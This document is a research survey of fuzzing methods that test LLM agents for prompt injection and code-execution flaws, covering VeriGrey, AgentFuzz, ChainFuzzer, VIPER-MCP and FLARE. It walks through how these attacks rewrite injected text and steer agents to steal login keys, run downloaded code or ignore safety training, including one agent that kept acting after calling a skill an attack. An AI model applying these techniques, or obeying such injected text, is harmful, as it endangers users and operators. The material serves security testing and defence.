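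But without task-linking, feedback adds only 2.1 points on the same hard tasks, likely because an agent has to start following the injected text before there is any partial progress to record. If it rejects every prompt immediately, the log contains only the user's own task each time, and the fuzzer has no partial progress to guide its next prompts.

The difficulty labels are a weak point in the explanation. AgentDojo's designers assigned them by hand, based on the number of steps and the sensitivity of the action. VeriGrey and the baseline both succeeded more often on hard tasks than on medium ones with all three models, so the labels don't rank the tasks by how difficult they are to achieve. Counting the tool calls each task requires would be a better test of whether feedback helps with long attacks.

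*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar interaction for an attack that rewrites its text after each failure. Before each rewrite, a simple program labels the run according to whether the agent completed the action, did part of it, detected the attack or ignored it. The tests targeted an agent using Qwen3.5-27B on InjecAgent, a benchmark of agents with tools. For attacks that cause direct harm, a plain instruction never worked. Rewriting it in response to the labels raised the success rate to 18.3%, and a good starting template with no rewriting reached 24.2%. Both together reached 66.7%, well above the sum of the two. Rewriting also gives the attacker extra attempts, so this experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

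*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from VeriGrey's, tests more directly how much traces help an attacking model. The team trained a model that can insert up to three injections into a single agent run and read the agent's responses in between. Against an agent using Qwen3.5-9B, the model succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases. Without the traces and the history of earlier attempts, it succeeded in 29.57%, a drop of 9.2 points, close to VeriGrey's 11.1.

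The 9.2-point drop from removing the history is harder to interpret because, in a control condition, replacing it with a history from unrelated tasks lowered the success rate by only 2.8 points. If the whole benefit came from accurate information about earlier attempts, the wrong history should have lowered the success rate at least as much as having none. Part of the 9.2-point drop may have occurred because the attacker was trained with a history in view and performed badly without one.

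### Was the black-box fuzzer a fair opponent?

VeriGrey measures its 33-point gain against a baseline that its designers wrote themselves, modelled on AgentVigil but without most of what makes AgentVigil effective. The baseline keeps every mutant, mutates every seed once and never scores a prompt, so earlier successes don't influence what it tries next. It also starts from a single standard template for each injection task, while AgentVigil starts from a varied collection.

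Wang and colleagues found that AgentVigil stalled or slowed without these parts, which suggests that black-box fuzzing can do better than the stand-in shows. But a direct comparison would be awkward because AgentVigil scores each prompt by averaging over many tasks. At about 35 tasks per prompt, VeriGrey's budget of 100 runs would cover fewer than three prompts.

Chen and colleagues ran AgentVigil itself on AgentDojo, against four models from 2026. They describe their own method as black-box, but it reads the agent's tool calls, which makes it gray-box.

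| Model | AgentDojo's fixed prompts | AgentVigil | IterInject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% | 32.4% |

The method with feedback did better on three of the four models, by 3.4 to 8.6 points, and slightly worse on the fourth. These margins are much closer to the 6.3 and 11.1 points in VeriGrey's ablation than to its headline 33 points. IterInject differs from AgentVigil in more than its use of feedback, so the margins are only a rough check.

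The comparison is also uneven because VeriGrey gives its mutator a guess at what the user asked for, which the baseline's mutator doesn't get. The mutator uses this guess to link the injected task to the user's task. VeriGrey's ablation removes the guess and the linking together, so the 26.7 points credited to task-linking include any benefit from the guess itself.

This isn't a problem for a company testing its own agent, because its engineers choose the user's task and can use it. An outside attacker would have to guess the task and might guess wrong. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues measured the effect of a comparable mistake on GPT-4o. An attack that addressed the user by the right name did about as well as one that used no name, but using the wrong name roughly halved the success rate, from 45.8% to 23.2%. Guessing the wrong task might do similar damage to a prompt built around it,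 although neither study tested this.

The feedback ablation avoids most of these problems because both versions use the same starting prompts, task-linking and guess about the user. The 11.1-point difference between them is therefore better evidence for gray-box fuzzing than the 33-point gap, and would still be if a stronger black-box fuzzer closed the rest of that gap.

### Testing against defences

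The VeriGrey paper repeats the comparison with four common defences switched on, using GPT-4.1 and a random third of the user tasks. The first column of figures shows how often the agent completed the user's task when there was no attack.

| Defence | User's task completed | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
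| Mark tool results as data | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Scan tool results with a detector | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Tool filter | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

How strong a defence appears can depend heavily on the attacker used to test it. Repeating the user's request cut the black-box fuzzer's success rate by more than half, but lowered VeriGrey's by only 4.5 percentage points. An engineer who tested only with the black-box fuzzer would have thought the agent much safer than it was.

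The detector stopped most attacks but also blocked much legitimate work. It aborts the run whenever it flags a tool result, and the agent completed only 50.4% of user tasks when there was no attack.

The tool filter reduced VeriGrey's success the most and had little effect on ordinary work. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model predicts which tools the task will need, and the scaffold blocks all others for the rest of the run. An agent that only has to summarise emails cannot send one, however persuasive the injected text is. VeriGrey's lead over the baseline also shrank to 4.6 points, perhaps because an agent with fewer tools gives a fuzzer fewer new tool calls to discover.

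The filter cannot stop an attack that needs only the tools the user's task already requires. Debenedetti and colleagues found this was true of 17% of AgentDojo's original test cases. VeriGrey's 17.4% is similar, but it comes from a different set of tasks and the match may be a coincidence. Debenedetti and colleagues also point out that the filter is of little use when an agent can't plan its tools in advance, for example when the task is described in an email it has to read first.

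The filter's effectiveness also varies between studies. When Chen and colleagues tested it on an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate fell to 0.4% for each of AgentDojo's fixed prompts, AgentVigil and their own method. Some models may draw up shorter lists of tools than others, which would make the same defence stricter.

### Gemini CLI

The designers next tried VeriGrey on Gemini CLI, which ran on a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the bug-fix scenario in which an attacker controls the security scanner, with a real bug from Django, a web framework. To avoid favouring either method, two of the designers agreed on ten injection tasks before the experiment, five classed as easy and five as hard. Each group of five had a budget of 50 agent runs, because a run of Gemini CLI costs much more than one in AgentDojo.

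VeriGrey succeeded on nine of the ten tasks and the black-box fuzzer on six. The whole difference came from the hard tasks, which involved files or settings outside the project's folder. VeriGrey succeeded on four of these and the black-box fuzzer on one.

One of the hard tasks was to extract private login keys from the user's home folder. VeriGrey's prompts twice got the agent to try, but it failed both times. Each attempt used a shell command that the fuzzer hadn't seen before, and a later attempt succeeded. Gemini CLI runs all shell commands through a single tool, so the fuzzer could tell these commands apart by their arguments but not by tool name.

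The task that both fuzzers failed was to set up a recurring job that downloads and runs a program. The agent's container lacked the scheduling software, so the agent would have had to install it first. In one run with VeriGrey, the agent downloaded and ran the program but never scheduled it. No prompt led the agent to install the software, and feedback can only preserve a step after some mutation has produced it.

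With only ten tasks, chance can change the totals considerably. With the tool filter added, VeriGrey succeeded on five tasks and the baseline on three, including one the baseline had failed without the filter. Removing tools is unlikely to make that attack easier, so that success was probably due to chance, and a difference of two or three tasks could be too. The agent was also allowed to act without asking for permission, so the experiment doesn't show how often a user who reviews each action would have caught the attack.

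### OpenClaw

The last experiment concerned OpenClaw, a personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. Users extend it with skills, each a script with plain-language instructions for using it. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to a public registry called ClawHub, and an agent can find and install new ones by itself.

VeriGrey's evaluation on OpenClaw uses ten skills from a collection of 74 that security scanners had flagged as malicious or as possible prompt injection. The ten were chosen because their harmful behaviour would be visible in the agent's trace, and each has its own oracle. With the skills in their original form, OpenClaw did something harmful for only one of the ten, whichever of the three tested models it used.

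VeriGrey then altered the skills, using up to 20 agent runs for each. OpenClaw carried out the malicious behaviour for all ten altered skills with Kimi-K2.5, for nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and for eight with GPT-5.2. In one case, the agent wrote that the skill was probably an attack but kept running commands, so a warning didn't mean that the attack had failed.

These results show that a model's resistance to malicious skills found in circulation is a poor predictor of its resistance to rewritten ones. They are weaker evidence that the feedback signal helps, because the designers compared the rewritten skills only with the originals and ran no black-box fuzzer on OpenClaw. The designers also changed the method, using an agent that converses with OpenClaw and calls the fuzzer when needed. Rewriting the skills without looking at any trace might have worked nearly as well.

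### Newer models

By the summer of 2026, the strongest models resisted injection much better than those in VeriGrey's AgentDojo tests. In one benchmark, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of attacks hidden in content that agents process, the average success rate against the three GPT-5.6 models was between 2.94% and 3.77%.

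The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest why extra attempts alone may not be enough. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 15 of them would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ = 38%,

but the measured rate was 20.0%. Some scenarios are evidently much harder than others, and repeating an attack on a resistant one accomplishes little. Those are the cases where a fuzzer most needs to learn from its failures, provided that the agent's tool calls still change when an attack comes close. An agent that ignores every injection and finishes the user's task in the usual way gives VeriGrey the same sequence each time.

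## AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer: steering an agent towards dangerous code

VeriGrey keeps any prompt that makes an agent do something new, whether or not it brings an attack closer. If testers already know which code is dangerous, they can use directed fuzzing, which scores each run by how close it came to reaching that code. AgentFuzz, presented in August 2025, applied directed fuzzing to agents and found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of 20 open-source projects. ChainFuzzer, released in March 2026, steers agents through whole sequences of tool calls and reports 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 projects.

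AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer search for a more traditional kind of vulnerability than AgentVigil and VeriGrey, which search for text that causes a model to do something its user never asked for. The vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer target are mistakes in the scaffold, where ordinary code passes the model's output to a function that can run commands or query a database. Developers can fix such mistakes without changing the model.

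### Measuring closeness to a target

Directed gray-box fuzzing began with AFLGo, an extension of AFL that Böhme, Pham and colleagues presented in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2017). Their main example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. A change of a little over 500 lines introduced the flaw into a library of almost half a million lines, and it went unnoticed for two years. Ordinary fuzzing would have spent most of its time on the rest of the library, but AFLGo lets a tester name the changed lines as targets.

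While compiling the program, AFLGo works out how far each block of code is from the targets. It uses a call graph, which maps which functions call which, and a control-flow graph for each function, which maps the jumps between its blocks. A run's distance is the average over the blocks it executed. AFLGo rescales this to a number d, which is 0 for the closest seed so far and 1 for the farthest, and uses it to adjust the energy that AFL would normally give the seed:

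T = 20^(−t/tₓ)

p = (1 − d)(1 − T) + 0.5T

energy = AFL's energy × 2^(10(p − 0.5))

Here t is the time elapsed, and tₓ is the time by which the tester wants the search to concentrate on the closest seeds. At the start, T is 1 and every seed gets its usual energy. By tₓ, T has fallen to 0.05, so the closest seed gets about 27 times its usual energy and the farthest gets about 1/27. The change is gradual because there may be no input that takes a seed the last step to the target, even if it is only one step away, while descendants of a more distant seed may reach the target by another route.

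AFLGo exposed Heartbleed in 19 minutes on average. Katch, a white-box tool that solves constraints to reach changed code, failed to expose it in 24 hours. Direction probably contributed little to the difference, because Böhme and colleagues had set tₓ to 20 hours. By the formula above, the closest seed was getting only about 18% more energy than usual after 20 minutes. The result mainly shows how quickly a gray-box fuzzer can run inputs. Comparisons with AFL are better evidence that direction helps. AFLGo reached its targets 3 to 11 times faster than AFL in the image library LibPNG, and 1.5 to 2 times faster in Binutils, a set of programming tools.

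*SeedSmith* (2026) notes that when the analysis misses a call between two functions, distances become unreliable and the fuzzer cannot steer towards paths that depend on that call. Starting inputs matter as well. In *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025), a language model helped write starting inputs that could reach the target, and the fuzzer used mutators designed for that target. It triggered 17 of 20 known vulnerabilities, compared with 5 for AFLGo. Reliable distances and good starting inputs are both harder to get for agents, because the analysis misses many of the calls in their code and their inputs are natural language.

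### Sinks and data-flow analysis

Security testers usually target sinks, which are functions that do harm if untrusted data reaches them, such as one that runs shell commands. Many programs call these functions safely, for example with a fixed command that outsiders can't alter, so testers use data-flow analysis to check whether outside input can reach the sink. The analysis traces the value passed to the sink backwards through assignments and function calls. If the value comes from something an attacker controls, and no check along the way makes it safe, the code may be vulnerable. Engineers call these flaws taint-style vulnerabilities because they treat untrusted data, and anything computed from it, as tainted.

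*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025), the paper on AgentFuzz, describes a real vulnerability in a popular agent, which the agent's developers have since fixed. The agent had three tools: a web search, a document search, and a document search that also checked permissions. The vulnerability was in the third tool. If the text it received included a certain label, the tool passed whatever followed the label to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. A user could therefore run code on the agent's server by phrasing a request so that the model picked this tool and copied the right text into its argument.

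Conventional analysis struggles here because the model sits between the source and the sink. The scaffold looks up whichever tool the model named and calls that tool's general-purpose "run" method. The tool can't be determined from the source code, so the call graph has a gap where the model chooses it. The model may also rewrite the data. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) therefore tracks content that the agent copies from a source to a sink separately from content that influences what the agent decides to do.

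### How AgentFuzz searches

AgentFuzz reads the agent's source code to choose its targets, then uses traces to steer towards them:

1. The designers listed dangerous Python functions by hand. These run shell commands, execute text as code, send network requests, fill in templates or query databases. AgentFuzz finds every place in the agent's code that calls one.
2. From each of these places it works backwards through the callers, recording the names of classes and methods. The result is a call chain. In the example, the chain links `eval` to the permission-checking search tool and stops there, at the gap.
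3. A language model reads the names in the chain, infers what the tool is for and writes an ordinary request that should need it. If the chain leads from a calculator to `eval`, the request might be to work out a sum.
4. The agent runs on the request while instrumentation records which methods execute. AgentFuzz scores the prompt and adds it to the seeds.
5. AgentFuzz picks the seed with the highest score and mutates it. One mutator rewrites the request so that the agent will choose the right tool, using the traces and scores of earlier attempts. The other changes the data in the request to satisfy a condition in the code.
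6. Once a run reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test payload, such as a command to print a number. The oracle checks whether the payload arrives at the sink.

The second mutator uses a technique from white-box testing. In the example, the search tool only reaches `eval` if its input contains the label. AgentFuzz finds the condition at which the run left the path to the sink, and a constraint solver computes an argument that would satisfy it. To get the model to pass on that argument, AgentFuzz finds the longest stretch of text shared by the prompt and the tool's actual argument, and replaces it in the prompt with the solved value. This works as long as the model copies the user's data word for word.

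The score combines three parts:

score = 0.5 × semantic score + 0.5 × (1 / distance) − penalty

A language model sets the semantic score, from 0 to 10, by comparing the names of the methods that ran with the names in the call chain. The distance is the number of steps in the control-flow graph between the run and the sink. The penalty is 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already picked the seed, plus 0.1 for each time it has picked any seed with the same call chain.

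Suppose three prompts are meant to reach the permission-checking search. The first gets the agent to call the right tool, but execution stops two steps short of the sink. With a semantic score of 10, it gets 5 + 0.25 = 5.25. The second leads to the plain document search, which has a similar name. Its semantic score is 8, but the graph has no path from that tool to the sink, so its distance counts as infinite and it gets 4 + 0 = 4. The third leads to a web search and gets 1 + 0 = 1. AgentFuzz mutates the first prompt. If seven attempts on it produce nothing better, the penalties bring its score below the second's, and AgentFuzz switches to the second prompt.

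With distance alone, the second and third prompts would have tied at zero, although one is a near miss and the other is nowhere close. The weights also make the search depend almost entirely on the language model's judgment, which can add up to 5 points, while the distance can add at most 0.5 before a run reaches the sink.

### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents that offer a web service, with GPT-4o running both the agents and the fuzzer. AgentFuzz found 828 places that call a sink and spent up to five minutes on each. It confirmed 34 vulnerabilities, all previously unknown. Bisheng had seven, AgentScope four, and AutoGPT, LangFlow, SuperAGI and DB-GPT three each. Chatchat, RagFlow and OpenAgents had two each, and Devika, XAgent, TaskingAI, TaskWeaver and Agent-Zero one each. AgentFuzz found none in the other six, which include Dify and PandasAI. A little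 over half of the 34 let an attacker run code or shell commands on the server. The fuzzer's language-model calls cost at most $6.90 per agent.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the harmless payloads with real attacks. All 34 worked, although 14 needed extra text to overcome the model's instructions or safety training, and 5 needed a way out of a sandbox. They observe that developers often write security rules into the prompt when a check in the code would be more dependable. The planner prompt in Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, included an instruction to reject risky requests, but AgentFuzz still found a way to run code.

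Liu and colleagues also ran LLMSmith, an earlier tool that looks for call chains without steering an agent along them. It found 10 of the same vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms, while AgentFuzz raised none. Feedback explains only part of AgentFuzz's lead. They attribute 16 of LLMSmith's 25 misses to its list of sinks, which has just three functions. The other nine came from gaps in the call graph, the problem that steering is meant to solve.

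Their ablation is a better guide to what the feedback is worth.

| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- |
| Full | 34 |
| Seeds chosen by distance, without the semantic score | 27 |
| Seeds chosen at random | 26 |
| First prompts only, no mutation | 25 |
| Generic starting prompts | 19 |

The first prompts alone found 25 of the 34, so many of these vulnerabilities were easy to reach for anyone who had read the code. Mutating seeds found nine more when the seeds were well chosen, but only one more when they were chosen at random. Choosing seeds by distance alone was barely better than choosing at random, as expected given the gaps in the call graph. Liu and colleagues report one count per version, so a difference of one or two could be chance, but the semantic score's contribution of seven is less likely to be.

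AgentFuzz probably missed more vulnerabilities than its reported recall of 97% suggests. That figure is its share of the vulnerabilities that either AgentFuzz or LLMSmith found, so it excludes any that both tools missed. Liu and colleagues examined 83 call sites that AgentFuzz had passed over and found one real vulnerability. At that rate, the unexamined sites would contain about ten more, though an estimate based on a single case is very rough.

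The missed vulnerability was in Devika, a coding agent. The harmful text enters in one message, the agent stores it, and it reaches the sink only during a second message. AgentFuzz tests single prompts, so it cannot find such cases. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a later tool that tests agents over several messages. That tool confirmed 11 vulnerabilities in LangFlow, compared with 3 for AgentFuzz. In Aider, another coding agent, AgentFuzz produced 171 call chains to 44 sinks but confirmed no vulnerabilities, while the newer tool confirmed 8.

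### VIPER-MCP: the same search on tool servers

Many agents get their tools from separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anyone can publish such a server, and a mistake in it affects every agent that connects. VIPER-MCP, released in May 2026, applies directed search to these servers. It first uses data-flow analysis to link each suspicious path to the tool that contains it, then tries to get an agent to call that tool with a harmful argument.

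*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) splits the feedback into two scores, each from 0 to 10, so that the fuzzer can change only the part of the prompt that failed. One score measures whether the agent chose the right tool, and the other measures how far the attacker's value got towards the sink. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the fuzzer rewrites the framing of the request and keeps its goal. If the tool was right but the value didn't reach the sink, the fuzzer keeps the framing and changes the value.

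In a test of a server called context-sync, the fuzzer had a working value by the third round, but the attack kept failing. Comparing that value with the request recorded in the trace showed that the agent was tidying up the odd characters before passing them on. The fuzzer then changed the framing until the value arrived intact, and it confirmed the vulnerability in the eighth round. Without the trace, it might well have kept altering a value that was already correct.

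Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories using GPT-5.4 and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which have received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. VIPER-MCP triggered a vulnerability in 120 of 130 vulnerable test servers, but in only 77 when it chose seeds at random. Two existing scanners flagged 47 and 35 of the vulnerable servers, and wrongly flagged 56 and 32 of 130 safe ones. VIPER-MCP flagged none of the safe servers.

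The test set favours VIPER-MCP, because it had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 servers. On the other 63 it succeeded at least 53 times, or 84%, still well above the scanners' overall rates. The same bias probably inflates the drop to 77, since servers on which the fuzzer could succeed only with good feedback were more likely to be in the set.

### ChainFuzzer: planning a route through several tools

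*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for dangers that arise when an agent combines tools. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and executes the file. Each step is a sensible part of the job, but together they execute text that a stranger put on a web page.

ChainFuzzer starts at the end of this sequence. It searches every tool's code for dangerous functions, using the same list as AgentFuzz, and marks a tool only if the tool's input can affect what the function receives. It therefore doesn't mark a tool that always runs one fixed command. In the example, this step marks the execution tool.

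It then works backwards to find tools that could supply that input. Two tools are linked directly if one returns something that the other accepts, as when a search returns a web address and a download tool takes one. They are linked indirectly if one stores data that the other later reads. For example, the execution tool runs files, so it links back to the tool that writes files. That tool can save what the download tool returns, and the download tool links back to the search. These rules also produce many chains that no user would need, such as summarising a document and then building a database index. A language model discards the chains that make no sense as a task. When Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand, they judged every link correct in 183.

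To get an agent to follow a plausible chain, ChainFuzzer has a language model write a request that goes through the steps in order, then runs the agent and records a trace that includes the agent's reasoning text. In a second call, a language model compares the trace with the planned chain and turns what went wrong into a constraint on the next prompt. A third call edits the request near the point of failure and leaves the part that already worked unchanged.

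The invented runs below show how the repairs in the patch example might go, using kinds of failure that Wu and colleagues describe.

| Run | What the agent did | First divergence | Constraint added to the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Searched, downloaded, then pasted the patch into its answer | It wrote no file | Save the download to a named file |
| 2 | Searched, downloaded, wrote the file, then passed its text to the execution tool | The tool needs a path and received text | Pass the path of the saved file |
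| 3 | Searched, downloaded, wrote the file, then asked whether to run it | It waited for approval | State that the user approves |
| 4 to 8 | Followed all four steps | None | None |

ChainFuzzer accepts a prompt only if it works five times in a row, because an agent may follow a chain once by luck. A prompt that works half the time would pass this test about 3% of the time. ChainFuzzer then plants a test payload in the user's request or in outside content, varies the payload's form if the model's safeguards block it, and checks the effect with an oracle suited to the type of sink.

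AFLGo and AgentFuzz reduce each run to a number and use it to choose among seeds. ChainFuzzer works on one prompt per chain and, unusually, uses the trace to diagnose what went wrong. It leaves the successful part of the prompt alone, so a repair is less likely to undo an earlier step.

### What ChainFuzzer found

Wu and colleagues tested ChainFuzzer on 20 open-source agents, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and LangFlow. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, and ChainFuzzer used GPT-4o. The agents had a total of 998 tools, of which 199 contained a sink that input could reach. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 candidate chains and produced stable prompts for 2,213. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. The experiment took 68 hours and used 120.8 million tokens, or about 330,000 per vulnerability.

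Wu and colleagues measured the effect of trace-guided repair on a sample of 200 chains, running each prompt ten times. Agents followed the planned chain in 27.05% of runs with the original prompts and 95.45% with the repaired ones. The share of prompts that worked five times in a row rose from 9.5% to 92.5%. Without repair, ChainFuzzer found 96 vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the total.

That drop is much larger than the ones in AgentFuzz and VIPER-MCP, but it mixes two effects. Repair gives ChainFuzzer both information from the trace and more attempts at each prompt. Wu and colleagues did not test a version that rewrote failed prompts equally often without seeing the trace, and some chains would surely have worked on a second or third wording. The other two ablations are cleaner tests because they kept the fuzzing loop running and changed only how the fuzzer chose seeds. They are also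 narrower, because the mutators could still use the traces. Good seed choice raised AgentFuzz's count by 31% and VIPER-MCP's by 56%.

Another ablation removed the step that links tools into chains, and the fuzzer then found 63 vulnerabilities. This is little evidence of how well the step works, because 63 is also the number of findings that need only one tool, and a fuzzer that never looks for combinations could hardly have found more.

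### How much the 365 findings mean

Wu and colleagues did not compare ChainFuzzer with any other fuzzer. AgentFuzz would have been an obvious choice, since its code is public and 13 of the 20 agents appear in both studies. ChainFuzzer's total of 365 vulnerabilities can't be compared directly with AgentFuzz's 34, because ChainFuzzer tested later versions of the agents with a different model and used about nine times as many tokens. Per million tokens, ChainFuzzer found 3.0 vulnerabilities and AgentFuzz about 2.5.

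The two studies may also count vulnerabilities differently. Each of ChainFuzzer's 365 vulnerabilities ends in one of 199 tools, so many must share a final tool, and repairing that tool could remove several at once. Wu and colleagues describe the 365 as unique but don't explain what makes two vulnerabilities distinct. Their paper lists no CVE numbers, whereas AgentFuzz's findings had received 23 when Liu and colleagues published.

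Sun and colleagues say that a tool built to run code should not count as vulnerable when it does so, and VIPER-MCP excludes tools whose purpose is to execute arbitrary commands. Wu and colleagues describe no such exclusion, and the patch example ends in a code execution tool. They have a reasonable case for including it, because a user who asks for a bug fix has not agreed to run whatever a stranger posted. The case is much weaker if the user typed the harmful command.

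That distinction affects most of the results, since the payload comes from the user in 225 of the 365 findings. How much this matters depends on where the agent runs. Someone using an agent on their own laptop can usually run commands there already, so they gain nothing by tricking it. On a hosted service with many customers, the same flaw could let one customer take over the server or steal the operator's keys. Liu and colleagues had hosted services in mind when they chose only agents with a web service. Wu and colleagues also mention hosted agents, but they selected projects by popularity and number of tools, so a developer has to judge whether each finding matters for their own deployment.

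In the other 140 findings, the payload comes from outside content, so they are closer to indirect prompt injection and apply to honest users as well. They still depend on what the user asks for, because ChainFuzzer revises the user's prompt until the agent follows the dangerous chain nearly every time. The final prompt may spell out every step and approve the last one in advance. A real user would probably just ask for a patch, and the agent might stop after downloading it. The findings show that a dangerous route exists, but not how often agents take it in normal use.

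Unlike VeriGrey, ChainFuzzer also needs the tools' source code. A company usually has the code for tools it wrote, but may not have it for a supplier's service. Without the code, ChainFuzzer cannot check whether a tool contains a sink, so it does not test chains that end there. Like VeriGrey, all three directed fuzzers work with hosted models.

The choice of sinks limits what directed fuzzing can find. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) argues that sink lists drawn up for web applications are too short for agents, and should also include code that writes to memory, loads skills or fills in prompt templates. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) partly addresses this by treating calls to a language model as sinks. But some failures involve no dangerous function. If an agent emails a private document to the wrong person, it is using its email tool as the developer intended,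 so measuring distance to a shell command would not help a fuzzer find the failure.

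## FLARE: coverage of behaviour in multi-agent systems

FLARE, a fuzzer released in April 2026, tests multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. It looks for malfunctions that can occur without an attacker or a dangerous function, such as endless loops and wrong tool calls. A language model reads the system's source code and lists the behaviours to cover, and FLARE uses coverage of that list as its feedback signal.

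*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 56 such malfunctions and 5 crashes in 16 open-source applications. (The paper's introduction gives 61 and 5, but 61 is the total.) FLARE's oracle probably accounts for most of these findings. On most of the applications, the coverage signal soon had little new behaviour left to measure, and the evaluation did not test how much the signal contributed.

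### A workflow that cannot end

ShortsMaker, one of the 16 applications, makes short videos with four agents. A script writer produces the text, a voice actor and a graphic designer turn it into sound and pictures, and a director assembles the video and is then supposed to end the workflow. Under the application's settings, no agent can take two turns in a row. After announcing the video, the director therefore cannot take the next turn to end the workflow, so the agents continue in a loop.

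ShortsMaker uses AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems. *Selector Group Chat*, a page of AutoGen's documentation, describes a conversation mode that applies the same rule by default, though developers can change this with one setting. The page's example also stops after 25 messages to avoid an infinite loop. A similar cap would limit the effect of ShortsMaker's mistake, but the director still couldn't end the workflow properly.

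Some endless loops can be found in the code without running the agent. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that lack an effective limit, and confirmed 68 failures in 47 of them. Their scanner leaves out cases where only the meaning of the messages shows that the agents are making no progress. To find those, a tester has to run the system and read the messages.

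### From source code to coverage

FLARE works in three stages: it analyses the code, fuzzes the system and then examines the logs.

1. A language model reads the source code, including the agents' prompts, along with notes on how AutoGen works. It writes a specification that covers the dependencies between agents, the way a run should end, each agent's task and the tools each agent should call.
2. From the same material, a model lists the behaviours expected of each agent. It adds three anomalies: producing no valid output for three turns, continuing after the stopping condition, and drifting away from the assigned task.
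3. The model also lists the legal orders of speaking. ShortsMaker has a fixed order, so its list has one entry. If its agents could speak freely there would be two, because the voice actor and the graphic designer both need only the script and could swap places.
4. The fuzzer picks a seed by weighted random choice, makes one mutant and runs the system.
5. Another model call maps the full log onto the lists and updates two measures:

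   within-agent coverage = behaviours seen so far / behaviours listed

   between-agent coverage = legal orders seen so far / legal orders listed

6. If either measure rises, the seed and the mutator gain a fixed amount of weight. If neither does, they lose it. The weights stay between an upper and a lower limit.
7. When time runs out, one model compares the logs with the specification and reports violations, and a second reviews its findings.

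FLARE allows some variation when matching a run to a legal order. For example, it merges consecutive messages from the same agent and ignores the order of steps that don't depend on each other.

### Why the user's request stays fixed

Most of the fuzzers described so far rewrite text, but FLARE changes how the agents are configured. Its mutators pick one agent and change its temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are), its model, or both. If the agents can speak freely, FLARE may also shuffle their initial order. FLARE generates a varied set of starting requests but never mutates them, because changing a request would change what counts as a correct result, and the specification might no longer apply.

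When a fuzzer rewords a request, some of the failures it finds can be invalid because the meaning has changed. In *Testing and Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems for Robust Code Generation*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fuzzed three multi-agent systems that write programs, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as the underlying models. This work came six months before FLARE, which its designers present as the first automated testing method for multi-agent systems. The fuzzer reworded programming problems that a system had already solved, and the oracle was whether the new program passed the problem's test cases. Lyu and colleagues examined 150 of the failures by hand and found that 14 were invalid because the original problem was ambiguous and the rewording had changed its meaning.

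Their feedback signal also differs from FLARE's. It adds the fall in the pass rate to a measure of how much the planning agent's plan changed:

reward = (passes before − passes after) / 10 + (1 − similarity of the plans)

The 10 is the number of attempts made on each problem. A plan can always change a little more, so this signal can't be exhausted, unlike a list of behaviours. It is unknown whether the signal improved the search, because this study has no ablation of the feedback either.

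Depending on the system, model and problem set, 7.9% to 83.3% of the problems solved in their original wording had a reworded version that the system did not solve in any of ten attempts. FLARE can find this kind of weakness only through its starting requests.

Because FLARE's mutations can give an agent a different model, some of the failures it finds may never occur in the version people use. If the speaking order is fixed, the fuzzer can change only temperatures and models, which is not much different from repeating the same requests.

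### Results on 16 applications

The applications are small, between 80 and 550 lines of code, and include a financial report writer, a chess simulation and a recruitment assistant. Hui and colleagues compared FLARE, running on GPT-4.1, with three other fuzzers. LLM-Fuzzer is a jailbreak fuzzer from the team behind GPTFuzzer, adapted here to vary the user's request. PythonFuzz and Frelatage are conventional fuzzers for Python programs, guided by code coverage.

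| Measure | FLARE | LLM-Fuzzer | Frelatage | PythonFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between-agent coverage | 96.9% | 84.4% | 87.4% | 71.9% |
| Within-agent coverage | 91.4% | 90.1% | 82.1% | 79.1% |
| Within-agent coverage, leaving out anomalies | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Crashes found | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Other failures found | 56 | No oracle | No oracle | No oracle |

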